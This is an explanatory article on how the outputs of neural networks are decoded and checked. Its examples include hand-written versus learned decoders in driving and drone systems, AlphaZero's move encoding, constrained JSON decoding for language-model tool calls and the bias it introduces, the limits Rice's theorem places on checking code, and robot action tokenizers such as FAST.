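# Human-designed decoders and learned end-to-end mappings: how the outputs of AI systems are interpreted and checked

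## What is a decoder, and what does it mean for one to be learned?

A neural network takes numbers in and gives numbers out. A decoder converts the output numbers into something usable, such as a move in a game, a turn of a steering wheel or the shape of a machine part. Engineers write some decoders by hand as explicit rules, and anyone who reads the rules knows what each output stands for. Other decoders are learned, which means a training process sets the conversion. Nobody has stated what the intermediate numbers in a learned decoder mean, so people have to find out by experiment. Many working systems mix the two kinds, and the mix affects how well people can interpret a system's outputs, check them before they take effect, or prove anything about them.

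Write *x* for the input, *f* for the network, *z* = *f*(*x*) for its output and *D* for the decoder. The action or design *a* is then

*a* = *D*(*f*(*x*)).

For a car, *x* might be a camera image, *z* a few numbers and *a* a steering angle. The decoder *D* is human-designed if engineers wrote its rules, and learned if its rules are contained in a network.

The word "decoder" has other uses. In transformers, the networks behind current language models, the decoder is the part that generates text piece by piece. In speech recognition, it is the search program that finds the most likely words for a segment of audio. *Learning to Generate Genotypes with Neural Networks* (2016) describes an autoencoder as a pair of networks, one that encodes an input and another, the decoder, that reconstructs the input from the encoding. An autoencoder's decoder is a learned *D* in the sense used here whenever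 someone uses the reconstruction as a design.

### Networks, training and interfaces

A network is a long arithmetic formula with adjustable numbers called weights. It runs in layers. A typical layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products, applies a simple operation such as replacing negative results with zero, and passes the results on. Training means setting the weights from examples.

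*End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) describes a network that a team at the chip maker NVIDIA trained to compute steering commands from camera images. The team collected about 72 hours of human driving and paired each image with the driver's steering command at that moment. The network had nine layers and about 250,000 parameters, nearly all of them weights. For each image, it computed a steering command, and a program compared this with the command it should have given. An algorithm called backpropagation then adjusted the weights to shrink the difference. No one labeled the edges of roads for the network.

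The layers pass vectors to one another. These are lists of numbers, and no person assigned a meaning to their components. Such a vector is called a latent representation. Researchers sometimes train an extra decoder purely to make a latent representation legible. For example, Schneider and Vlachos (2020) turn the contents of a layer back into images that people can look at, in *Explaining Neural Networks by Decoding Layer Activations*. An interface, by contrast, is a point where information passes in a form that engineers defined, such as a list of detected cars with a position and speed for each.

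A system is modular if it has interfaces between its parts. *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training* (Shalev-Shwartz, 2016) contrasts modules that each have "a clear semantic meaning" with an end-to-end system, a single network that learns the whole task from pairs of inputs and desired outputs.

Dividing a network into parts on a diagram does not create an interface between them. In *Limits of End-to-End Learning*, Glasmachers (2017) points out that designers may intend one part of a network for vision and another for planning, but end-to-end training does not enforce those roles, and even checking whether the parts perform them is hard. In a smaller example, Bojarski and colleagues designed the last three layers of their network to act as a steering controller, but conceded that they could not say where the detection of road features stops and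 control begins.

### One vector, two decoders

Suppose a network receives an image of a road and outputs *z* = (0.2, 1.4, −0.3).

The first decoder is a written rule. The three numbers stand for left, straight and right, and the car takes the action with the largest number, which here is straight. A reader can also tell that left had the second-largest number, that the action would change only if one of the other numbers exceeded the middle one, and that the car will take one of these three actions whatever image comes next.

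A different written rule gives the same vector a different reading. The softmax, a standard formula, first converts the three numbers into positive shares that add up to one, here about 0.20, 0.67 and 0.12. The rule then subtracts the left share from the right share, multiplies the difference by 10 degrees, and turns the car right by that angle. Here the angle is negative, so the car turns left by about 0.8 degrees. The numbers and their labels are unchanged, so the meaning must depend on both the vector and the decoder.

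A real drone has flown on a rule much like this one. Smolyanskiy, Kamenev and colleagues (2017), in *Toward Low-Flying Autonomous MAV Trail Navigation using Deep Neural Networks*, built it to follow forest trails. Their network outputs six probabilities, three for the way the drone faces relative to the trail (left, centre, right) and three for its sideways position on it. A written formula then computes an anticlockwise turn:

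turn = 10° × (facing right − facing left) + 10° × (shifted right − shifted left).

A drone in the middle of the trail with facing probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, the last for "right", turns 6 degrees anticlockwise, to the left. The label describes where the drone is pointing, and the formula corrects for it. Someone who read the labels without the formula would expect the drone to turn right.

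Now the learned case. Feed the same three numbers to a second network that outputs a steering angle in degrees, with positive angles to the right. Here is one small enough to work by hand:

*h*₁ = max(0, 1.5*z*₁ + 0.5*z*₂ − 2*z*₃)

*h*₂ = max(0, −*z*₁ + 2*z*₂ + *z*₃)

angle = 4*h*₁ − 3*h*₂

The vector (0.2, 1.4, −0.3) gives *h*₁ = 1.6 and *h*₂ = 2.3, so the angle is −0.5, or half a degree to the left. All eight of this toy decoder's weights are visible, but they don't give the vector's second number a fixed meaning. Raising that number from 1.4 to 1.5 moves the wheel 0.4 degrees further left. If the vector is instead (0.2, −1.4, −0.3), raising the second number by the same 0.1 moves the wheel 0.2 degrees to the right. No single label, such as "straight", fits the number in both cases. A reader can say that the decoder turns the original vector as a whole into half a degree left, but only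 after doing the calculation.

There is a general reason for the difficulty. Suppose *f* puts out its first and third numbers in swapped order, and someone swaps the matching weights in *D*. Every image still yields exactly the same angle. The same holds for any reversible linear scrambling *A* of the vector, since

*D*(*f*(*x*)) = *D*(*A*⁻¹(*A* *f*(*x*))).

If a network outputs *A* *f*(*x*) instead of *f*(*x*), and the decoder first undoes *A*, the final steering angle is the same even though the numbers passed to the decoder are quite different. Training that scores only the final angle gives both versions the same score. A written decoder removes most of this freedom to choose the intermediate numbers. For example, if its rule defines the first number as "left", a network that swaps left and right steers the wrong way and scores worse on the training examples.

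### Three questions about an output

A human-designed decoder settles what the output means, but not what will happen when the system acts on it or why the network produced it. People easily confuse these three questions.

In the toy case, the written rule determines that the vector means "go straight", but not where the car ends up. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (Bojarski, Chen and colleagues, 2020), a later report on the NVIDIA steering project, explains that a real car's path depends not only on the steering angle but also on the car's dynamics and geometry, the road surface and the sideways slope of the road. Other parts of a system can also intervene. On the forest drone, a separate network looked for people, animals and other objects. When one filled more than a set share of the image, the drone stopped and hovered, whatever turn the formula had computed, even though the meaning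 of the six probabilities had not changed.

The NVIDIA project also shows why the third question is separate. To teach the network to recover from drifting, the engineers warped real images so that the car appeared off-centre. The warping distorted utility poles and other upright objects in a way that depended on how far the image had been shifted. Bojarski and colleagues recognised that a network might learn to steer by this distortion instead of the road. On a training image, such a network could output the same angle as one that steered by the road, so a reader who knew exactly what the angle meant and where it would take the car still could not tell which network had produced it.

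### From written to learned

The contrast between human-designed decoders and learned mappings is one of degree. The 2016 car's makers described it as end-to-end, but its output was still a quantity with a unit, 1/*r*, where *r* is the turning radius in metres, negative for left turns and positive for right. An output of 0.02 means a right-hand curve with a radius of 50 metres. The engineers chose 1/*r* because *r* goes to infinity on a straight road. Human-written software also still processes the outputs of such networks. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) notes that when a network outputs a speed and a steering angle, additional controllers, which are simple feedback formulas, have to convert them into acceleration, braking and steering torque.

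It helps to trace the computation back from the action towards the input. In a car like this one, the torque comes first and then the turning radius, and engineers defined both. The network's layers come next, and nobody defined the quantities they compute. It matters how far back the last human-defined quantity is and how much a reader can learn from it.

In a hand-written expert system, a program made of if-then rules, you can trace an output through the rules all the way back to the input. In a modular car, you can trace it back through a hand-written planner to a list of objects before you reach a network. On the forest drone, you can trace it back only to six named probabilities, and in the 2016 car only to a single number.

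That quantity can reveal more or less even when the learned part stops in the same place. By 2020 the NVIDIA network output a trajectory instead of a steering angle, and a separate controller guided the car along it. The training target was a list of 100 points in space, one metre apart. The network still had no human-designed interfaces inside it, so the steps between pixels and output were as opaque as before. But a person reading the output could now see a planned path instead of a single angle for the present moment.

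An interface also holds only the information engineers thought to include, even if each of its numbers has a clear meaning. Smolyanskiy and colleagues explain that if the forest drone had used only the three facing categories, it would have counted as facing straight when flying parallel to the trail but close to its edge. It would have made no correction and would eventually have hit branches.

Robots fill in the rest of the range. Zhong, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models*, cover networks that take images and an instruction and output robot movements. They sort what such systems produce on the way to a movement into eight kinds:

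- language descriptions, such as "pick up the cup"
- program code
- affordances, which mark where on an object the robot should act
- trajectories
- goal states, for instance a predicted picture of the finished task
- latent representations
- raw actions, the low-level commands that a robot executes directly
- reasoning in words

Of the eight, the survey lists latent representations as uninterpretable. Raw actions, at the other end of the system, have defined units, but it is hard to tell from a short sequence of motor commands what task they serve.

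A system can also have a human-readable stage between two learned ones. In Hi Robot, one of the robot systems in the survey, a first network writes the next subtask in ordinary language and a second network turns that sentence into motor commands. The sentence has its usual English meaning, but training alone determines what the arm does in response. VoxPoser, another system in the survey, also has a human-readable stage, but an explicit procedure follows it. Its networks produce a map of where to act, and a motion-planning program converts the map into movement.

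### The older choice in evolutionary computation

The distinction comes partly from evolutionary computation, where researchers have long treated the mapping from code to design as something to choose. An evolutionary program randomly varies a population of candidate solutions and keeps the better ones. It varies the genotype, which is a stored description, and tests the phenotype, which is the thing described. *Simple Genetic Operators are Universal Approximators of Probability Distributions* (2022) calls an encoding direct when the two hold the same information, as when both are the same string of bits. In every other case, a decoder *D* has to build the phenotype from the genotype, which takes the place of *z*.

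Koziel and Michalewicz, in *Evolutionary Algorithms, Homomorphous Mappings, and Constrained Parameter Optimization*, use the word "decoder" for a procedure that turns a genotype into a solution. Their example is the knapsack problem, which asks for the most valuable load within a weight limit. The genotype is a sequence of items, and the decoder takes each item in turn if it still fits. Suppose the limit is 8 kg and the items are a tent (5 kg), a stove (4 kg) and a rope (3 kg). Given the order tent, stove, rope, the decoder packs the tent, skips the stove and packs the rope. Given the order stove, rope, tent, it packs the stove and the rope and skips the tent. Every order gives a legal load, however blindly the search produced it, because the decoder never adds an item that would exceed the limit.

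They also give conditions for a good decoder. Each feasible solution should have an encoding, and each encoding should lead to a feasible solution. All solutions should have the same number of encodings. Decoding should be fast, and a small change in the encoding should make a small change in the solution. The knapsack rule breaks the first condition, since no order of the three items produces a bag containing only the rope. This is not necessarily a fault. Koziel and Michalewicz cite a remark by a colleague, Davis, that a decoder may be better if it cannot express inferior solutions. Whoever writes the decoder decides in advance which solutions it can produce. The engineers who evolved antennas in simulation also made such a decision.

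Evolutionary decoders can also be learned. *Meta-Learning an Evolvable Developmental Encoding* (Montero, Plantec and colleagues, 2024) describes how such representations are traditionally built by a delicate manual process, and notes that generative networks can take over this work where examples of good solutions exist. The paper's own system needs no examples. It grows mazes on a 16-by-16 grid in which every cell runs the same small network and consults a shared genotype, a string of eight letters from a four-letter alphabet, which allows 65,536 strings. An outer search adjusts the network's weights, favouring networks for which an inner search over strings finds many different, well-connected mazes. The learned weights, not a person, determine what each letter does, so the researchers had to analyse the finished system to learn how the string guides the growth of a maze.

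## What does a human-designed decoder reveal, and what does it leave hidden?

In the maze system, researchers had to analyse the finished network to learn what the genotype's letters did. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for playing chess, shogi and Go, uses a network that outputs thousands of numbers for each chess position. In this case, the designers had already assigned every number to a move before training began.

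### A chess move in 4,672 numbers

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) arranges the numbers in 73 layers, each an 8-by-8 grid like the chessboard, for a total of 4,672 entries. Each entry's square identifies the piece to move, and its layer identifies how to move it. The first 56 layers cover straight-line moves of one to seven squares in each of eight compass directions. The next 8 cover the knight's jumps. The last 9 cover moves in which a pawn reaches the far side of the board and becomes a knight, bishop or rook. If a pawn reaches the far side by a move in the first 56 layers, it becomes a queen.

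Suppose White is about to make the first move of a game, and the entry for square e2 in the layer "north, two squares" holds 0.3. This means the network gives a probability of 0.3 to picking up the piece on e2 and moving it two squares north, which here is the common opening move of the king's pawn. A reader can interpret the entry without knowing anything about the network's internal layers, but does need to know the board position, because the same entry later in the game could describe a queen's move.

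Many entries describe impossible moves, such as "from e2, north, seven squares", which runs off the board. Counting the moves that fit on an empty board leaves 1,858 entries that could be legal in some position. A written rule, called masking, sets the probability of all other entries to zero, along with that of any move that is illegal in the current position. It then scales up the remaining probabilities until they add up to one. If the legal moves have a total probability of 0.8, the pawn move's 0.3 becomes 0.375. Because the mask comes from the rules of chess, a correct implementation can never play an illegal move, even if training went badly.

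AlphaZero chooses its moves with a search program that uses the network's outputs, so the 0.375 is not the chance that it will play the move. In training, the program ran 800 simulations for each move. Each simulation followed a line of play, favouring moves with a high probability, a high estimated value and few earlier visits. The estimated value is a second network output, a single number for the expected result of the game. In matches, AlphaZero plays the move that the simulations visited most often. This can be a move with a low probability if the network gives high values to the positions that follow it. So a reader who knew exactly what all 4,672 numbers meant could still predict the wrong move.

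The designers could have chosen other readable encodings. Silver and colleagues also tried a flat list of moves instead of the stack. Training was slightly slower, but the final strength was almost identical.

### Move 37

A move in Go is an even simpler output than a move in chess, because the player either places a stone on one of 361 points or passes. On 10 March 2016 in Seoul, AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program, played the second of five games against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the history of Go. For move 37 it chose the point P10.

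Everyone watching could see which move AlphaGo had played. Google Arts & Culture recounts that one commentator called it original while he checked his screens for an error. DeepMind co-founder Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, recalls that professional commentators first took the move for a mistake. He calls it decisive because about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it.

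An essay published the day after the game, *stonefight at the goke corral* (2016), disagrees. It cites expert commentary that put Lee ahead for several stretches after move 37, and it says he stumbled near the end because he was short of time. AlphaGo's evaluation reportedly showed a steady advantage during that last phase. So people who had the full record of the game agreed on where the stone was but still disagreed about what the move had achieved.

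Google, DeepMind's parent company, also put the chance of a human playing move 37 at 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo could estimate this because it had first learned from games between human experts. But Google gives the same figure for Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, the only one he won. The figure measures how unusual a move is for a human player, so it doesn't distinguish between two unusual moves that work for different reasons, or between a brilliant move and a silly one.

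Fan Hui, the European champion who had lost to AlphaGo five months earlier and then advised its makers, was also unsure about the move at first. After about ten seconds he saw how the stone connected with the black stones already on the board. This is a good explanation of why the move might be strong, but to explain why AlphaGo chose it, someone would have to show that the same connections affected the network's numbers and the search. Researchers later extracted some chess concepts from AlphaZero's layers, but the move encoding gave them no such concepts to start from.

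### From text to a tool call

Language models have a less obvious kind of human-designed decoder. The model's raw output is a probability for every token in its vocabulary, where a token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. A program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Text alone does not move money or change a database, so engineers connect the model to tools. These are ordinary functions that software runs when the model writes a request in an agreed form. The form is often JSON, a notation for named fields. A request for a refund might look like this:

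`{"tool": "refund_order", "order": "A1047", "amount": 40}`

A JSON schema lists the fields a request must have and the values each may take. Here it might require the refund amount to be a whole number of dollars from 1 to 50. The decoder is the program that reads the fields and calls the refund function. As with a chess entry, a person can look up what each field stands for.

Models do not always keep to a schema. One remedy is to check the finished text and ask again if it fails. JSON Schema's *dottxt case study*, which presents the approach of a company that sells software for structured output, points out that retries multiply costs, add seconds of delay and may never succeed. Constrained decoding prevents the invalid text instead:

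1. Before the model starts, software turns the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for building valid text, and turns the grammar into an automaton. The automaton keeps track of the current place in the format and of what may come next.
2. The model computes a probability for every token.
3. The automaton finds the tokens that cannot lead to valid output.
4. The software sets their probabilities to zero and scales up the others until they add up to one.
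5. The software picks a token, the automaton moves on, and the process repeats from step 2.

The third step is the hard one because tokens do not line up with the symbols of a grammar. A single token may contain both a closing quotation mark and a comma. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) presents a method for computing in advance which tokens can fit which sequences of symbols, which keeps the check fast during generation.

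The fourth step is the same operation that AlphaZero applies to illegal moves, but here it happens many times in a row. Suppose a company owes a customer 75 dollars, and the model writes numbers digit by digit. After the field name "amount", it gives a probability of 0.6 to the digit 7, 0.2 to the digit 4 and 0.2 to a quotation mark, which would begin a word. The schema requires a number, so the mask removes the quotation mark, which raises the probability of the 7 to 0.75. If the software picks the 7, no second digit can follow it, because every number from 70 to 79 exceeds the limit of 50. The result is a valid request to refund 7 dollars, and nothing in it shows that the model would probably have gone on to write 75.

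A schema can hide a bigger problem in the same way. BoundaryML's *structured outputs create false confidence*, a vendor's blog post, imagines software that extracts data from pictures of receipts and is given a picture of an elephant. In free text, the model could reply that the picture isn't a receipt. If the schema has room only for a shop, items and prices, the model can't object and still produce valid output. Engineers can add a field for objections, but they have to think of it beforehand, much as the forest drone's makers had to think of adding its sideways position.

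### How masking changes the odds

The 7-dollar refund is an instance of a general distortion. Suppose a model can start its output with token A or token B, each with probability 0.5. After A, the model, left alone, would complete a valid output with probability 0.1. After B, it would do so with probability 0.9. The probabilities of the two kinds of valid output are therefore

A, then a valid ending: 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05

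B, then a valid ending: 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45

Of all valid outputs, 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.45), or 10%, start with A. When the software masks step by step, it removes neither first token because both can lead to a valid output, so it picks A half the time. The mask then forces a valid ending, so 50% of outputs start with A instead of 10%.

*The Parser Already Knows* (2026) gives a more extreme case. All strings of five binary digits are equally likely, but the grammar allows a string that starts with 0 to continue only with 0s. This leaves 17 valid strings, 00000 and the sixteen that start with 1, and each should come up one time in 17. With masking, 00000 comes up half the time, because the first digit is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, and every string that starts with 0 must become 00000.

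The mask doesn't account for the probability *c* that the model, writing freely from this point, will finish with valid output. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) calls this probability expected future grammaticality. To get the right proportions, the software would have to multiply each token's probability by the value of *c* after that token, then scale the products to add up to one. In the example, the products are 0.05 for A and 0.45 for B, which scale to 10% and 90%. The mask only checks whether a valid ending exists, so it treats a 10% chance of reaching one the same as a 90% chance.

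AlphaZero avoids this problem because it chooses a chess move in a single step. No later step can make the move invalid, so scaling up the probabilities of the legal moves keeps their proportions intact. The distortion appears when software splits one decision into several steps and masks the invalid options at each one.

There are ways to correct this distortion. The simplest is rejection sampling, in which the model writes freely and every invalid output is thrown away. This gives the right proportions, but it wastes half the attempts in the example, and a format that the model produces once in a thousand tries would take about a thousand attempts per output. In 2024, Park and colleagues proposed a method they called grammar-aligned decoding. It starts with estimates of *c* that are too high and lowers them whenever earlier samples run into invalid text. *Future Validity is the Missing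 Statistic* (2026) computes the correction exactly for some simple kinds of grammar. It also lists uses where the distortion matters, such as database queries with probabilities attached. If someone runs a masked model 100 times and takes the share of each answer as the model's confidence, those shares partly reflect the mask.

### Do format constraints make answers worse?

A separate dispute is whether requiring a format harms a model's reasoning. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) started much of it. The paper tested five models of that time on reasoning and classification tasks, with nine combinations of prompt wording. The reasoning tasks were school mathematics problems (GSM8K), tracking shuffled objects, and Last Letter, which asks for the last letters of several words (for "Ada Bruno Carla David", the answer is "aoad").

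They compared free text with several ways of getting a format: instructions in the prompt, a provider's "JSON mode", and free text that a second step converts. On reasoning, stricter formats generally did worse. On classification, JSON mode often did as well or better, perhaps because it limited the possible answers. Later they tested GPT-4o mini with OpenAI's newer schema option, which guarantees that a reply fits a given schema. The average scores, in percent, were:

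| Task | Free text | Instructions | JSON mode | JSON schema |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94.6 | 87.2 | 87.0 | 91.7 |
| Shuffled objects | 82.9 | 81.5 | 76.4 | 81.8 |
| Last Letter | 83.1 | 84.7 | 76.0 | 86.1 |

The strictest format beat free text on one task and trailed it by 1 to 3 points on the others. Those gaps are smaller than the variation between prompts, which was about 4 to 6 points for free text on these two tasks.

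Some of the largest drops in the study had little to do with masking. On Last Letter, every GPT-3.5 Turbo reply in JSON mode put the "answer" field before the "reason" field, so the model had to answer without first writing out its reasoning, known as a chain of thought. The "reason" label would also mislead a reader, since text written after an answer cannot have helped to produce it. In another test, which used only instructions and no masking, Claude 3 Haiku scored 87% on GSM8K when the prompt just asked for JSON and 23% when the prompt also specified the fields. Tam and colleagues also report that about 60% of Claude's JSON replies on GSM8K did not parse, a failure that masking would prevent.

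Kurt replied in *Say What You Mean* for .txt, the company behind the case study above. Castillo, in *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, found the reply compelling for one model, Llama 3 8B. He agreed that poor prompts, unfair comparisons and the use of an AI model to extract answers accounted for most of the reported loss. His own tests still found that structured outputs can hurt performance.

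By 2026, researchers had begun to separate the effect of the output format from the effect of the mask that enforces it. In *Thinking Before Constraining*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) let a model reason freely until it produced a trigger token, and only then switched on the constraint. Later that year, in *Constrained Decoding*, the same group ran a more controlled comparison on eleven open models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, keeping the prompt and the expected format the same with and without masking.

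They also give a proof for the case where the reasoning is already written and only the answer remains. Let *P* be the probability that the model writes the correct answer freely, and let *Z*₁, *Z*₂ and so on be the shares of probability that the mask leaves at each step along that answer. Masking divides by these shares, so the new probability is

*P* / (*Z*₁ × *Z*₂ × … × *Z*ₜ).

If the correct answer fits the constraint, the probability cannot fall, because no share can exceed one. Answers that do not fit the format count as wrong in both settings.

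This is consistent with the distortion. In the earlier example, suppose the correct answer is the valid output that starts with B. A single free attempt produces it 45% of the time, and masking raises that to 50%. Rejection sampling, which preserves the model's own distribution over valid answers, would raise it to 90%.

The experiments fit the proof. In one comparison on Last Letter, a second model extracted answers from identical written reasoning. Masking raised accuracy from 60.7% to 66.1% for the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, and from 86.8% to 89.9% for Qwen3.5-9B. Most of the gain, up to 17.4%, came from constraints that carry information about the answer, such as "exactly four letters", while the JSON brackets contributed much less. The result is somewhat special because the length of the answer is rarely known in advance in real tasks.

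Results were still erratic when models reasoned inside JSON. Qwen3.5-9B averaged 77%, with a spread of 27 points, compared with 89.9% when it reasoned freely first. Qwen3-8B, however, did better inside JSON than outside it. The proof does not cover these cases, because constraining the reasoning can remove good reasoning as well as bad. When the researchers forced models to begin with "Let's think step by step", accuracy generally rose, but one model lost 6.6% on competition mathematics.

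Large models may behave differently. *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026) tested the generation of structured records such as orders and invoices. Constraints raised one weak model's accuracy from 0% to 75%, but cut the first-attempt accuracy of Hermes-4-405B from 92.5% to 35.0%. The controlled comparison only covered models up to 32 billion parameters, so it doesn't rule out masking as the cause of this drop.

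Training may also prevent the loss. *GrammarRL* (2026) adapts a model to a grammar in advance, without examples of correct outputs. Across three tasks and three model sizes, this improved constrained output by an average of 9.8 points when the software always picked the most likely allowed token. It seems that part of the loss comes from a mismatch between what a model would tend to write and what the format allows, and that both can be changed.

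Current evidence suggests that masking a short final answer rarely hurts, at least in small and medium models, but forcing the reasoning itself into a format sometimes does, so a format that seems convenient for the reader can change the answer.

### When the output is a program

Every decoder in this section so far has had a small set of meanings. If engineers enlarge the set, readers can still understand each output but can infer less from it about what will happen.

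In the refund tool example, if a customer has 12 orders and the amount is a whole number of dollars from 1 to 50, there are 600 possible requests. A person could list them all, decide which are acceptable and know that no single request costs the company more than 50 dollars. But a hundred requests could cost 5,000 dollars unless the software behind the tool also limits how many it accepts. The request also doesn't show whether the customer deserved a refund or why the model decided to give one.

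A shell command, a typed instruction to a computer's operating system, is harder to judge. Anyone who knows the notation can read `sh cleanup.sh` as "run the commands in the file cleanup.sh", but its effect depends on what the file contains when the command runs. The same command might delete temporary files on one machine and a customer database on another.

With a general code interpreter, the model writes a whole program and software runs it. Constrained decoding can still guarantee that the program is well formed, since programming languages have grammars too. But Rice's theorem, published by Henry Rice in 1953, rules out a similar guarantee for what programs do. It states that, for any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack, such as "outputs 7 for some input", no procedure can take an arbitrary program and always determine correctly, in finite time,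 whether it has that property.

No checker can correctly predict, for every program, whether it will delete the customer file. If such a checker existed, we could take any program *P* and build a new one, *Q*, that first runs *P* in isolation, where it cannot touch the file, and then deletes the file. *Q* deletes the file exactly when *P* finishes, so running the checker on *Q* would determine whether *P* ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for all programs.

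The theorem rules out only a checker that takes any program in a general language as input and always decides correctly whether it is safe. People can still prove that a particular program is safe, and for many short programs the answer is obvious at a glance. A checker can also reject every program it cannot settle, though it will then reject some harmless ones. Engineers can restrict the language, for example by banning loops without a fixed limit, so that every program finishes. Real computers have finite memory, which makes the question decidable in principle, but there are far too many possible memory states to go through.

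Even a simple task like paying refunds shows the difference between the tools. Through the narrow tool, the model has to send a separate request for each refund, and ordinary software can compare each one with the limit. Through an interpreter with access to the payment system, the model can write three lines of code that refund every order in full. The code is easy to read, but to know how much money it will pay out, a reader has to know how many orders the database holds, what each customer paid, and how the refund function handles orders that were already refunded.

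Engineers give models code interpreters because a narrow tool can do only what its designers foresaw. If a customer paid for one order with two cards and wants a refund to only one, the refund tool has no field for that request. A program written by the model can handle it, but someone then has to check whether it did so correctly.

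## How do robot models turn their outputs into movement?

A robot arm accepts a much narrower kind of output than a code interpreter does. Its controller takes a short list of numbers many times a second, usually a target angle for each joint or a target position for the gripper. These numbers have physical units, so an elbow angle of 0.3 radians means the same bend whichever network produced it. Robot models differ in the steps that lead to these numbers and in how much of those steps a person can read.

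Most vision-language-action models (VLAs) start from a network trained on text and images that outputs tokens. To make such a network move a robot, engineers need an action tokenizer. Its encoder turns recorded movements into tokens for training, and its decoder turns the network's tokens back into movements.

### Uniform bins

The simplest tokenizer divides the range of each number into equal bins and gives each bin a token. OpenVLA, an open VLA from 2024, works this way, and PyTorch's *VocabTailActionTokenizer* reproduces its arithmetic. Suppose a recorded gripper movement, scaled to between −1 and 1, has the value 0.5.

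1. There are 256 evenly spaced bin edges from −1 to 1, about 0.0078 apart. The value 0.5 falls between the 192nd and the 193rd, so it belongs to bin 192.
2. The vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, and the rule subtracts the bin number from that. The token is 32,000 − 192 = 31,808.
3. To decode the token, the software takes the middle of bin 192, which is about 0.502.
4. It then converts 0.502 to a physical movement:

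movement = *q*₀₁ + ½ × (0.502 + 1) × (*q*₉₉ − *q*₀₁)

Here *q*₀₁ and *q*₉₉ are the 1st and 99th percentiles of that movement in the training data. If they are −10 mm and 30 mm, the gripper moves about 20 mm. Rounding introduces an error of less than a tenth of a millimetre.

OpenVLA writes seven tokens for each time step, three for position, three for rotation and one for the gripper. A reader who knows a token's place among the seven and the percentiles can convert it to millimetres or degrees. For example, if the percentiles are −20 mm and 20 mm, token 31,808 means 10 mm. Adding up the small movements in the sequence shows where the gripper should go, but not the purpose of the movement, such as reaching for a cup.

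Bins produce too many tokens. Seven numbers at 15 steps a second make 105 tokens a second, and a two-armed robot that folds shirts at 50 steps a second needs 700. Pertsch, Stachowicz and colleagues found in *FAST* that bins also make training worse when steps are very short, because each movement is almost the same as the last and a network can score well by copying. They trained a small network to draw a smooth curve through four points and varied only the number of steps in the curve, from 25 to 800. With bins, the errors grew steeply as the number of steps increased, until the network only repeated its first value. On real robots, networks trained with bins made no progress at clearing a table or folding T-shirts.

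### FAST

FAST, the remedy that Pertsch and colleagues proposed, encodes a whole second of movement at once. As a simplified example, suppose a single coordinate has scaled values of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 over four time steps.

First comes the discrete cosine transform, which JPEG images also use. It rewrites *H* values *a*₀, *a*₁ and so on as *H* coefficients:

*C*ₖ = Σₜ *a*ₜ cos(π/*H* × (*t* + ½) × *k*)

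For the four values, the discrete cosine transform gives the coefficients 2.0, −0.63, 0 and −0.04. The first is the sum of the values, the second measures the overall trend, and the later ones measure faster wiggles. FAST then multiplies the coefficients by a scale, here 10, and rounds them to 20, −6, 0, 0. With several coordinates, it puts the integers for the slowest components of all coordinates first. Finally, byte-pair encoding replaces frequent runs of integers with single tokens, so "−6, 0, 0" might become token 233.

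Decoding reverses each step and returns 0.22, 0.39, 0.61 and 0.78. Only the rounding loses information. The table of merged runs comes from counting in the training data, but the decoder has no neural network and anyone can follow it by hand. On the shirt-folding data, FAST needs 53 tokens a second instead of 700.

A single token, however, no longer corresponds to a particular movement. Each integer affects every moment of the second, so changing −6 to 6 would make the whole motion run backwards. One token can also cover integers for several coordinates. The tokens before it determine which integers it covers, because the decoder fills its grid of coefficients in order from the start. The same token could set the average height of the gripper in one sequence and a slight tremor of the wrist in another. A reader has to decode the entire sequence to learn what the robot will do. The result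 is the same list of movements in physical units that bins would have given.

Some token sequences cannot be decoded. Liu, Han and colleagues point out in *OAT* that the network's tokens may not expand to the right number of integers. A chunk of ten steps and seven coordinates needs 70 integers, so if the tokens expand to only 69, the decoder's output is undefined. Some of the network's outputs can therefore have no meaning even when engineers have written every rule of the decoder.

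Similar movements also do not always have similar tokens. In *X-Tokenizer*, Kang, Shi and colleagues (2026) added slight random noise to recorded movements and counted the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the old tokens into the new ones. At the highest noise level, tokens from bins needed about 0.6 edits per original token, and tokens from FAST needed about 1.4. FAST's figure was higher because the noise changed how it grouped the integers.

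### Steering a robot with inserted tokens

FAST tokens are hard to read, but it is easy to convert a chosen movement into them because the encoding runs in both directions. Chan and Kao (2026), in *Steering Autoregressive Vision-Language-Action Policies via Action Token Intervention*, used this to let people guide a robot arm from a keyboard. Each key press stands for one of six directions. A standard formula converts the direction to joint velocities, and FAST's encoder converts those to tokens. The software inserts a few of these tokens into the output of the model, π0-FAST, normally at the start, and the model generates the rest of the sequence. This required no retraining.

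In one test, four blocks stood around a bowl and the instruction did not say which to pick up. With one inserted token, the arm took the intended block in 38% of trials, compared with 25% by chance. With two tokens it did so every time, and with six it did so in 94% of trials but took a less direct path and tended to overshoot. When Chan and Kao inserted two tokens later in the sequence, the robot still put a block in the bowl, but less often the intended one. This is to be expected from FAST's ordering, since the early tokens hold the slow components that set the overall direction.

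Seven people then used the keyboard on two household tasks. Success at putting a toy banana in a drawer and closing it rose from 10.0% to 72.5%, and success at swapping objects rose from 16.7% to 93.8%. The baseline was the robot acting alone, so the gain includes the effect of the people's knowledge of the task and doesn't show that inserting tokens is a better way to control the robot than using a joystick.

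Nobody had to interpret a token in these experiments. The method needs an encoder and a token order in which a few early tokens determine the direction. A learned tokenizer could in principle have both.

### Small errors that add up

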